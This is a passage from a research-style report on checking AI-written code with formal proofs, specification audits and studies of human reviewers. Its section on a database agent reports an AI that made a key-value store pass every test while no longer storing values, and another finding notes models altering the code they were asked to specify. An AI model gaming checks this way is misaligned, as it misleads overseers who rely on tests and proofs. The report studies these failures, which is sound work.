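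The project therefore also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, leaving about 850 disagreements, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. If the proof is sound, the new interpreter does exactly what the rules require, so a disagreement with CPython points to the rules or to something else in the trusted base.

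Whole-number division shows how the two methods complement each other. In Python, `-7 // 2` is -4, because the result rounds down. Ordinary division in Rust rounds toward zero and gives -3, so an agent could easily make this mistake. Python's whole numbers can also grow without limit, while Rust's usual ones can't. Here is what each method would do with some hypothetical errors:

| Error | Proof against the rules | Random comparison with CPython |
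|---|---|---|
| The code rounds toward zero, though the rules say to round down | Fails | Finds it quickly |
| The code goes wrong above 2^63, though the rules set no limit | Fails | Finds it only if a program produces such a large number |
| The rules themselves say to round toward zero, and the code obeys them | Succeeds | Finds it quickly |
| The rules and the code share an error in a rare case | Succeeds | Probably misses it |

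Random comparison is weakest against rare errors. An error that appears in one in ten million random programs has about an 84% chance of going undetected in 1.7 million tests. The proof would catch such an error in the code, but not in the rules. Human control over the interpreter therefore depends on whether people wrote the rules, or at least read them carefully, and rules for even part of Python are far longer than the bank ledger's contracts.

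Andrews and Zhang are working toward a formal account of CPython, starting from its existing code. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, translated its functions line by line into Lean, tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about it. A second agent reviewed the work and has accepted 4,071 functions so far. The project covers about 16% of CPython.

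Only the original code is frozen here, and the theorems apply to the copy. The theorems can also depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. For example, every proof about the function that calculates a range's length assumes that the step isn't zero. The project has still produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. These bugs complicate using CPython as a specification, because a faithful set of rules would require a new interpreter to reproduce them.

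### lean-zip: AI-written code and proof

An AI model also wrote lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved a theorem about it. In plain notation, the theorem is

```
for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GB,
    decompress(compress(data, level)) == data
```

Users of a compression program care about this property most, and a person can understand it in seconds. But two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it too, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite, which makes such a trivial solution implausible, but a test suite covers only the inputs it contains. The theorem doesn't cover damaged or malicious files either, because it concerns only data that lean-zip compressed itself.

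kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when an outsider fuzzed the program. According to an extract that jmason.ie (2026) published, 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the application's own code. They did reveal two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, and the other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The person who fixed lean-zip's specification would not have found the second bug by reading it, however carefully, because the runtime was in the trusted base.

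### A live service: AI-written code without a proof

It may not be possible to write even a rough specification for software with many users. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the company's move from Python to Rust for the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the main request-handling code in about a week. Checking it was harder, because users of a live service come to rely on untested and undocumented quirks.

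Anthropic used the old service as the reference, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed differences between the two versions. The old service defined the right answer, as `slow` did for `fast` in the classic bit trick, but no solver checked every input. The comparison can reveal a difference only in a situation that somebody tries. It also can't check a new feature, because the old service has no matching behavior to compare it with.

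## Audits of code that passed a verifier

Projects that have a proof usually report only that the verifier accepted the program. Vempaty and colleagues measured how much that result covers by checking their three questions separately: *acceptance* (did the verifier approve the proof?), *binding* (does the proof refer to the written specification?) and *fidelity* (does that specification capture what the user wanted?).

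Their task of returning the largest number in a list shows two ways to get a wrong program past Dafny, in simplified notation:

```
accepted, but not bound:
    isMax(list, r):   r is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger
    max(list):        (no postcondition)
                      body:     return 0

accepted and bound, but not faithful:
    isMax(list, r):   r >= 0
    max(list):        ensures   isMax(list, r)
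                      body:     return 0
```

The unbound version has a correct definition of the maximum, but nothing connects that definition to `max`, so Dafny has nothing to prove about the result. The unfaithful version is the program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and its proof is valid because 0 >= 0.

### How many accepted programs had a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline that other researchers published in 2025, in which a language model writes each program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming tasks.

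| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of accepted programs whose postcondition names a predicate or function from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For most of these programs, Dafny proved properties such as termination, but nothing about the program's answer. Accepted programs could therefore still give wrong answers, and at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted HumanEval programs failed an extended version of the benchmark's tests.

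The model was following its instructions. The worked example in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition, only a few expected results. Dafny assumes these are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

### Why "98% vacuous" overstates the finding

Since only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs passed the binding check, it's tempting to conclude that the other 98% had vacuous proofs. The check can't support that conclusion because it looks only at names. It collects the names in each postcondition and passes the program if any of them belongs to a predicate (a named true-or-false condition) or function in the specification. Both good and bad postconditions can end up on either side:

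| Postcondition of `max` | Binding check | Wrong answers it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | None |
| `isMax(list, r)`, defined as `r >= 0` | Passes | Only negative ones |
| The full requirement, written out in place | Fails | All |
| `isMax(list, r)`, defined as the full requirement | Passes | All |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and another 3.4% had one that named nothing from the specification. Some of the postconditions in that 3.4% may have been good, and Vempaty and colleagues make the same point about their check, despite the word "vacuous" in their title. The defensible figure for HumanEval is therefore the roughly 95% of programs with no postcondition, and it comes from one model using a prompt whose example had no contract. On LiveCodeBench v6, more than three-quarters of the programs with a postcondition had one that named nothing from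 the specification.

Even that figure is weak evidence about programs whose specification a person wrote. When the contracts are fixed, a grader or comparator requires binding for acceptance, but fidelity and invented axioms remain problems.

Results from Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, give some idea of how large the fidelity problem might be. VCG enforces the binding check on every component, but a model still writes the specifications. For two sets of Rust tasks, the researchers ran hidden tests on the programs in which every component had a proof. In one set, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%), and in the other, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). Weak specifications could explain many of these failures, but so could the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that feeds in the test data, or mistakes in the tests.

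A program can also depend too closely on its specification. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent turns eligibility rules into a Dafny predicate and another must reconstruct the rules in code. Agreement between the two is some evidence that both read the rules correctly. The audit therefore searches for programs that simply call the predicate, because they satisfy the postcondition automatically and copy any mistake in the predicate. The call would do no harm if a person had written the predicate correctly.

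### Running a specification on right and wrong answers

The most direct test of fidelity is to run the specification itself. A postcondition relates an input to an output, so a program can evaluate it on pairs that people already know to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, three possible postconditions of `max` give these results:

| Output | Correct? | `r >= 0` | `r` is in the list | `r` is in the list and nothing is larger |
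|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0 | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 5 | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

An output of 0 exposes the weakest postcondition, but only an output such as 5 or 3 exposes the middle one. The test therefore catches a weak postcondition only if its wrong answers include one that exposes the weakness.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, built a tool for this called Post2Exe, which translates Verus postconditions into ordinary Rust programs. Their benchmark has 1,006 programming-contest problems, and an AI agent drafted most of the specifications for experts to review. To get wrong answers, they asked a model for subtly broken versions of each correct program, made small mechanical edits to the code, and altered correct outputs. Each problem has on average about 250 right answers and 2,250 wrong ones.

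Post2Exe found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong answer. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition set conditions for results that were -1 or actual positions, but it didn't exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted -9 and -8 as positions.

The tool couldn't translate 152 postconditions, about 15%, some because they range over unlimited sets of values. Harder problems had more of these. Experts reviewed the 152 by hand and found another 13 that were too weak. Across all checks, 132 of the 1,006 specifications needed correction.

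One of the corrected specifications was for a function that works out how many burgers of two kinds use up given amounts of tomato and cheese. It returns two numbers, or an empty list if no combination works. In plain words, the change was this:

```
before:   if the result has two numbers, a solution exists
after:    the result has two numbers exactly when a solution exists
```

The original specification accepts an empty list for every order, so a function that always reports "no solution" would satisfy it. Two expert reviewers at first disagreed about whether it needed fixing, which suggests that such errors are hard to spot by reading.

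Vempaty and colleagues also ran Post2Exe on their own results. They put the 1,316 VCG programs that had a complete proof and passed the hidden tests through VeriContest's full set of checks, and only 535 (40.7%) passed. Since the code had already passed tests and a verifier, most of the other 781 probably failed because of their specifications. In an ordinary project, nobody would notice a faulty specification, because the program works. It matters later, when an agent rewrites the function and the specification is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes.

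The models in these tests wrote code far more reliably than they wrote specifications. With a single attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of VeriContest's problems and an adequate specification for 57.2%.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools and 75 minutes for each of 581 similar problems. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that human competitors had written to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%, but would have reached 76.6% if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. Newer models may well write and judge specifications better, but the test cases still need to be run even when a model approves a specification.

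Testing also requires someone who knows which answers are wrong, so tests with tied bids could not expose the gap in the auction contract.

### Asking the verifier to reject wrong programs

A verifier can also test a specification. *MutDafny* (2025) introduces faults into a verified program and verifies it again. If the changed version still passes, the specification is weak, unless the change didn't affect the program's behavior. In one example, deleting one `if` block makes a program always return an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it.

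A rejection is harder to interpret, because the verifier may reject a broken program either because the specification excludes its behavior or only because the old invariants no longer fit the new code. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) show in *Spec-Harness* how this can distort a specification's score. They took a Java method that switches letters between uppercase and lowercase, and measured what share of 33 altered versions failed verification. With an exact postcondition, 94% failed. Even with a specification that required nothing, 9% failed, because OpenJML couldn't prove a range check in the altered code.

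Spec-Harness avoids this by leaving the program out. It fixes one input and one output, then uses OpenJML to try to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that the specification rejects it. Only a completed proof counts, and if neither attempt succeeds, Spec-Harness discards the case.

For the letter-switching method, a language model had written a contract roughly like this:

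```
changeCase(c):   requires  c is between 'A' and 'z'
                 ensures   if c is a lowercase letter,
                           the result is an uppercase letter
```

OpenJML accepted the method and its contract. The postcondition is too weak, because it allows Q as the answer for b and any answer for B. The precondition is too strict, so the proof doesn't cover characters such as +, which the method correctly returns unchanged. Repairing the contract requires a stronger postcondition and a looser precondition, and nobody could work that out from one overall score.

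Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models for existing Java code:

- 22.7% had no postcondition.
- In 5.6% of cases, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe.
- Only 35.6% accepted most right answers and rejected most wrong ones.

The last figure is approximate, because the tool's overall verdict matched that of two human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications. Several of the models are also old.

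Whether a specification lacks postconditions seems to depend heavily on the prompting method. About a third of the accepted specifications had no postconditions under two of the methods, compared with 2.6% under another. A simple search can find missing postconditions. Weak postconditions are a more serious problem, because finding one requires a wrong answer that the specification should reject but accepts.

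### When the proof is about something else

A proof can also be about the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss this problem in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a formal-methods company. When a language model translates TypeScript into Lean, any theorem is about the translation rather than the original code, as with the Lean translation of CPython. In one benchmark, a model described the coordination service ZooKeeper as storing votes in a set, which kept outdated votes, while the real code uses a table in which new votes replace old ones. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

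Fixed contracts largely avoid this gap because the agent writes the program in a language the verifier understands, and that same program then runs. The gap returns if another tool translates the program afterwards, as in VCG.

Tolmach and Klaus also give an example of a specification that changes the question. A model had to formalize a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model's version was

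```
for every whole number x >= 0:   if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51
```

No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim can be proved. The only error is the words "whole number", which a reader could easily mistake for a harmless technical detail.

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) describes a subtler mismatch between an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid motion and its Lean version. Researchers found that the Lean version needed a stronger assumption in one place, so it proved a weaker result than the written argument.

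### The database that stopped storing data

The clearest case of a missing requirement comes from a program that passed tests, not a verifier. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test but no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its values predictably from a starting number, so the program kept only that number and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it.

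Krentsel and colleagues argue that a proof leaves two gaps open. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. In this case, the written requirements did not include keeping whatever values users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues remark that few people would think to write down that a database must store its data. The *model gap* is the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones, since real users' data doesn't follow a formula.

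That may be true of someone listing goals for a benchmark, but it is less plausible for someone writing a contract. The obvious contract for `get` already includes the requirement:

```
for every key k, value v and store s:    get(k, put(k, v, s)) == v
```

A program that keeps only a starting number can't satisfy the contract, because it covers every possible value. Here, a person who had to write a postcondition would probably have closed the requirement gap, and with the words "for every", it would not have mattered that the benchmark's values were predictable.

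The contract still allows a program that keeps everything in memory and loses all the data when the machine restarts. Requiring the data to survive a crash takes a formal description of what a crash does, and Krentsel and colleagues note that such a proof may assume the disk saves data in a way that it doesn't. They think people can rule out both missing requirements and false assumptions only for narrow, fixed problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, and even then the proof would not cover the circuit's timing or power use.

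Agents can also speed up a database without giving up correct answers. In *GenDB-V* (2026), they started from a slow, verified program that completed only 2 of 22 standard queries within a minute each. The finished engine was 2.2 to 4 times faster than DuckDB, an established database, on a large version of the same benchmark. The proof covers the engine's answers to all queries in the supported part of the query language, but not its speed, which was measured. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes the same method in lean-zip, where agents repeatedly rewrote the compression code and could keep a change only if the proof still worked.

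### Errors that turn up before the proof is complete

Defenders of formal methods reply that writing a specification is useful even if nobody finishes the proof. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications with Claude. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that appear when operations happen in an unexpected order), even though nobody had proved the toolkit correct.

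Tolmach and Klaus explain why this works, using the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. Before proving anything about the queue, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations must run without interruption. The code already contains an answer to each question, perhaps an accidental one, and writing the answers down can reveal that two of them conflict. Agents in Vero likewise exposed contradictory requirements by proving that no program could meet them.

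The 16 fixes are useful whether or not Claude's Lean version was accurate, because people can check each one against the real code. But they don't show how many bugs remain. If a person writes the specification, that person also decides how the queue should behave. In Cherny's experiment Claude did the formalizing, so people could see its decisions only by reading the Lean code or reviewing the 16 changes afterwards.

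## Studies of people writing sketches and checking specifications

Sketching keeps people in control only if they can write the structure of a program and tell a good specification from a bad one. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on one short function at a time.

### Writing the structure

The longest of these experiments, at 440 hours of work, is also one of the oldest. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested ANPL on 400 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the participant has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then produce a Python program that applies it. If the rule is to color the largest shape red, a user might write this sketch (a made-up example in simplified notation):

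```
solve(grid):
    shapes  = "find the connected shapes"(grid)
    largest = "pick the largest shape"(shapes)
    return    "color this shape red"(grid, largest)
```

The phrases in quotation marks are the holes. Suppose the program colors the wrong shape, and the user traces the error to the second hole, which received the right shapes but returned the widest one. The user can then replace that hole with a smaller sketch:

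```
pick the largest shape:
    sizes = "count the colored cells in each shape"(shapes)
    return  "find the shape with the highest count"(shapes, sizes)
```

The model fills the two new holes and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. If either fails, the user can split it again.

Nineteen Python programmers tried each puzzle both with ANPL and with ordinary ChatGPT, in random order. Both systems used GPT-3.5. With ChatGPT, participants could read and edit the Python but couldn't write a whole function from scratch.

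| | ANPL | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the model's first answer | 23.5% | 16.8% |
| Solved after working with the system | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Solved without seeing any Python (4 people, 40 puzzles) | 89.9% | 37.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to oversight, because those four people had to steer the program without reading its code. But they had already solved the same puzzles with both systems, so they knew what the program had to do.

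The comparison also favors ANPL somewhat, because Huang and colleagues kept only recruits who could operate it correctly and wanted to continue. Even so, participants' success rates with ANPL ranged from 17% to 96%, a wider spread than with ChatGPT. Participants did better with ChatGPT when they had used ANPL on the same puzzle first (62.5%, against 54.5%). Huang and colleagues suggest that using ANPL had taught participants to break problems into parts. Practice on the puzzle can't easily explain the improvement, since using ChatGPT first didn't improve results with ANPL.

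The ANPL programs averaged about 10 lines, compared with 26 for the Python, but they weren't quick to write. The 440 hours come to roughly half an hour per attempt, including time spent working out the rule and waiting for the model.

A tool can also draft the sketch. The one in *Sketch Then Generate* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) derives an outline from the user's prompt as they type. For example, it infers a class containing a function from "a PyTorch dataset with a loader function", and the user can accept or ignore the suggestion. The tool relies on the prompt's grammar, so "a sort function with a for loop" gives it more structure to infer from than "a sort function that runs in O(n)", which only specifies the running time.

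Chen et al. had only informal feedback from colleagues, who said the outline helped them control the model. They found it useful even when it was partly wrong, because they expected the model to correct it. The tool allows this, since its prompt asks the model only to keep its edits to the outline minimal. Relying on the model for corrections is reasonable when the outline is a hint, but it would defeat the purpose of a sketch that the model must not change.

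### Writing the specification

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested whether writing more of a specification in English leads to better code. The 72 participants had all taken courses on software requirements. Each used ChatGPT to write a Python function that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could cover a set of requests. A third wrote no specification. Another third filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last third had a longer template that also asked for invariants, forbidden behavior, edge cases and tie-breaking rules.

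| Specification written first | Average failures on 33 hidden tests | Predicted pass rate minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | +23 percentage points |
| Short template | 19.7 | +6 |
| Long template | 11.4 | −22 |

The short template helped very little, but the long one nearly halved the failures. The difference between the groups was large, though it was uncertain in one of the study's adjusted models. The failure rate fell most on tests of invariants, from 93% to 31%.

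Even so, only one of the 72 programs passed every test. Some tests checked rules that the task description didn't mention, such as what counts as normal working hours, so some failures may have been reasonable choices that differed from the researchers'. A person writing a specification for their own use would at least know which choice they wanted.

Onagh and Nayebi say that explicit specifications improved people's judgment of the code. But the long template made people about as pessimistic as the others were optimistic, and the short template produced the most accurate predictions. Pessimism is the safer error because it leads to an unnecessary check instead of an undetected bug.

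Formal contracts are harder to write. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students with six weeks of Dafny experience each tried to complete contracts and proofs for textbook routines such as reversing an array, three by hand and three with an AI tool. With the tool, they succeeded on 18 of 21 attempts (86%). An agent working under fixed contracts would have written the loop invariants for them. But the students had help from test assertions in their files, which Dafny would accept only if the contracts were right. Someone writing the first contract for a new program doesn't have that feedback.

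### Reading a formal specification

The most direct test of how well people read specifications comes from Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions, each with an English description, correct code and a postcondition written by an older GPT model. Participants judged whether each postcondition was correct, meaning that it never rejected a right answer.

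Participants recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not their judgments were right. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would do well.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. In plain words, the two postconditions were:

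```
correct:     every element of the result is in both lists,
             and the result is sorted, with no duplicates

incorrect:   the result equals a sorted list of
             every element of list 1 that is also in list 2
             and appears exactly once in the result
```

For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1. The second postcondition keeps both 1s from the first list, so it requires the result to be 1, 1. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition realized it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the first postcondition approved it.

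The first postcondition also has a serious weakness. It accepts an empty list for any input, but it counts as correct in this study because it never rejects a right answer.

Under fixed contracts, accepting wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting right ones, because an agent's failure to prove correct code will probably lead someone to investigate. Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants to rate how completely each postcondition described the function. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the number of bugs each postcondition could catch, where 1 would be perfect, which is thin evidence for their conclusion that people can tell strong specifications from weak ones.

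English explanations didn't help overall. Comments that left out part of the postcondition made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment. This matters because an obvious way to deal with a hard-to-read specification is to ask the model to explain it.

Participants who spotted an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who missed the error. In a follow-up study, ten people thought aloud as they worked. They usually decided that a postcondition was wrong after trying it on a specific input and output. Their judgments based on intuition were mistaken in 7 of 12 cases.

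Training may not solve the problem. *STL* (2023) found that people don't naturally understand specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "every request eventually gets an answer". It also found that experts in formal methods overestimate how readable these specifications are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a temporal-logic property can pass the usual automatic checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

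How a condition is written also affects how easily people understand it. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023) asked people to read a precondition and decide which of three inputs it allowed. On average, they were faster and more accurate with preconditions from one tool than with those from another.

People's opinions of a specification are a poor substitute for such tests. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a contract language for C reviewed AI-written contracts for 14 functions from real software. They rated these contracts about as clear and accurate as the reference contracts. But the students weren't looking for planted errors, and the Python programmers had been just as confident when they were wrong.

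### Answering questions about what the program should do

People may find it easier to judge an example than a formula. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool built to take advantage of this. TiCoder has a model write several versions of a program and looks for a test that some versions pass and others fail. It asks the user whether the test shows the right behavior, then discards the versions that are inconsistent with the answer.

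Fifteen people, more than half of them from universities, used TiCoder on three short Python functions. For each function, they had to pick the correct version from five or decide that none was correct. Each participant used a different form of the tool for each function.

| What the participant did first | Correct decisions | Average time | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and saw all five versions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
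| Said whether two proposed tests were right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the right output for two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Saying "yes" or "no" to a test was clearly better than reading all five versions. The results for supplying an output were less conclusive, and the differences in time could be due to chance. The answers helped partly by removing one or two wrong versions, which left less code to read.

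One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone agreed when TiCoder proposed 0, but half the participants said 3 when they had to give the answer themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. In another task everyone rejected the wrong outputs it proposed, so people weren't simply agreeing. Still, a single wrong answer from the user makes TiCoder throw away every correct version of the code.

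*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLP, a three-part system that asks people about a program's steps instead of its outputs.

The first is a *documentation layer*. After a model has written a Python program, VLP translates it into restricted English, mostly by fixed rules. The translation preserves every branch and loop, whereas an ordinary summary might leave out a faulty condition. A language model describes only the parts that fixed rules can't make readable, such as calls to libraries. Yuan and colleagues examined 394 bugs in code from two models, and 325 were visible in the English version.

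The second part, a *mismatch detector*, breaks the user's request into separate requirements and links each one to any matching lines of documentation. A language model then looks for requirements or lines with no match, and for linked pairs that conflict. If the user asks to combine A and B and the program averages them, VLP highlights that line and prompts the user to confirm whether they want an average. The user can accept a suggested fix, keep the line or explain what they meant, and VLP changes the Python to match.

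The third part is a verification module. The documentation can include preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Once the user has approved them, a model checker searches, up to a limit, for inputs that violate them. A language model separately checks that the program uses its libraries properly.

VLP raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the benchmark and model. But these results give little evidence of how well it would work with people, because a language model acted as the user and had access to the reference solution. Real users often don't know the right answer so precisely.

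In the main study with real users, four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience worked on eight tasks that the model had failed at first. Each person used VLP for two tasks and three rival methods, including TiCoder, for the other six. VLP's final success rate was between those that the simulated users had reached with two different models. VLP slowed people down on short tasks, but on longer ones it took less time than methods with similar success rates. These comparisons are rough because each method had only 16 attempts.

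The number of questions may limit the method. With GPT-5.4, VLP asked about 9 questions per general programming task (roughly 40 lines of code) and 86 per financial task (roughly 330 lines). Between half and two-thirds of the questions led to a change in the code, and many of the rest took up the user's attention without benefit. The detector can also miss a problem, and the user is then unlikely to look at the line that contains it.

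VLP is closer to guided review than to sketching, because the model chooses the structure before the user sees the first question. The user therefore has more control over the program's behavior than over its design.

### Letting the AI write the skeleton and specification

Writing a skeleton takes effort, so people may leave that to the AI as well, as they have already begun to do in everyday programming. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, almost all of them first added in 2025 or later. Developers or agents write these files in ordinary English, and an agent can draft one in minutes.

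The study also included interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for this way of working. The practitioners said that agents were more reliable, but that planning and review took more time. They mostly talked about checking code against its specification when a change was finished, not as the software developed further. Many specifications also contained implementation details, which may help the agent but go out of date when the code changes.

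When an AI writes the specification, the person has to check that too. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) argues that this only moves the problem of trust from the code to the specification, and that checking such specifications usually requires costly human review. It proposes having a model write the same specification separately in two very different formal languages and accepting it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch a mistake in one version, but if the model misunderstands the request in the same way both times, the two versions will agree and both will be wrong.

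The Python experiment gives some idea of how well people would spot errors in specifications written by a model, since a model wrote its postconditions. Suppose one specification in ten is wrong, and people accept 74% of the right ones and 51% of the wrong ones, as the participants did. About 7% of the accepted specifications would still be wrong, so review would reduce the share of wrong specifications by less than a third. The participants also had correct code and a description to consult, which is more than a person would have when reading a contract for code that doesn't exist yet.

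None of these experiments tested whether people notice when an AI has designed a bad structure for a program with many modules. Such a structure could divide the work badly or give one module access to data it doesn't need, and questions about inputs and outputs might never reveal either problem.

A short specification gives people time to check it, but they still need a way to find its errors. The postcondition that nine people in ten misjudged was a single statement. This weakens the usual argument that people can read a skeleton and its specification closely because they are much shorter than the code. ANPL's sketches were indeed less than half as long as the Python, and the saving could be greater when a hole is a whole module.

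Examples can provide one. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a TiCoder session about the same task of finding the elements two lists share. The user rejects a test in which duplicates remain, which settles the point that most readers of the incorrect postcondition had missed. A solver could also check the weak postcondition that 92% approved, as with the auction contract, by looking for two results it permits. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it would find both a single 1 and an empty list. The user would only have to say whether an empty list is acceptable, without reading the formula.

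## Studies of people reviewing AI-written code after the fact

Reviewing finished code is much like checking a specification, because the reader has to notice an error in text that looks plausible. Few experiments have measured how well people do this with AI-written code.

### Experiments with faulty code

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers planted bugs in code that an AI assistant gave to students working on programming problems. Most of the bugs were small local changes, such as a different operator or number, and resembled mistakes that students might meet in practice. A made-up example in the same style is a function that counts passing grades when the pass mark is 50:

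```
correct:   count the grades where   grade >= 50
planted:   count the grades where   grade >  50
```

The two versions give different results only if somebody scored exactly 50. A student can find the error by reading the condition closely or by testing a grade of 50, but not by testing only grades of 30 and 80.

The experiment covered 917 students and 2,636 sessions, 89.57% of which ended in success. The success rate is encouraging, but it measures finished work, not how many bugs the students found. A student whose program fails a test can ask the assistant for new code and succeed without learning what was wrong. Exercises also have known right answers, unlike a new feature in a real product.

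In the small TiCoder experiment, participants without the tool's questions did worse. They made the right choice (one of five versions, or none) 40% of the time, when guessing would have given about 17%. But comparing five versions could be harder than reviewing one, because there is more to read, or easier, because the differences between versions show where to look.

For comparison, the Python programmers who judged postconditions recognized 49% of the incorrect ones. The tasks are too different to say whether people judge code or specifications more accurately, but neither result justifies much confidence in reading alone.

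People reviewing code also tend to trust it too much, like the participants in the template experiment who wrote no specification. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who program for scientific research and found that they relied mainly on informal checks, with over half saying they ran the code. Programmers with less than about four years of experience were more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience were more confident in themselves. Inexperienced programmers, who are less able to find mistakes, may therefore also be less likely to suspect them.

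The TiCoder and template experiments used single functions, but a pull request can change dozens of files. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes older research on human-written code, which found that the size and spread of a change affect both the reviewer's workload and how well defects are detected. Results from short functions probably overstate what people can find in a large change.

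### Records of agent-written pull requests

Many studies of real projects use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev includes pull requests that can be linked to an agent by its account name, a label or other data attached to the change. It will therefore miss AI-written code that a developer submits without these markers.

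Researchers often use a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular repositories. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of these and Claude Code 1.4%, so the results mostly describe how people handled the work of Codex as it was in 2025.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks). Maintainers had merged 61% of them into the shared code. Only 11% had no human comment. By contrast, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Duma and colleagues found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests. The studies may have selected different pull requests. They also counted different things, since a maintainer can comment without reviewing any code, for example by writing "duplicate, closing this."

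Review rates also change quickly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected the full pull-request histories of a set of public repositories and found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. Agent pull requests still got less discussion for their size than human ones, and maintainers merged them several times faster.

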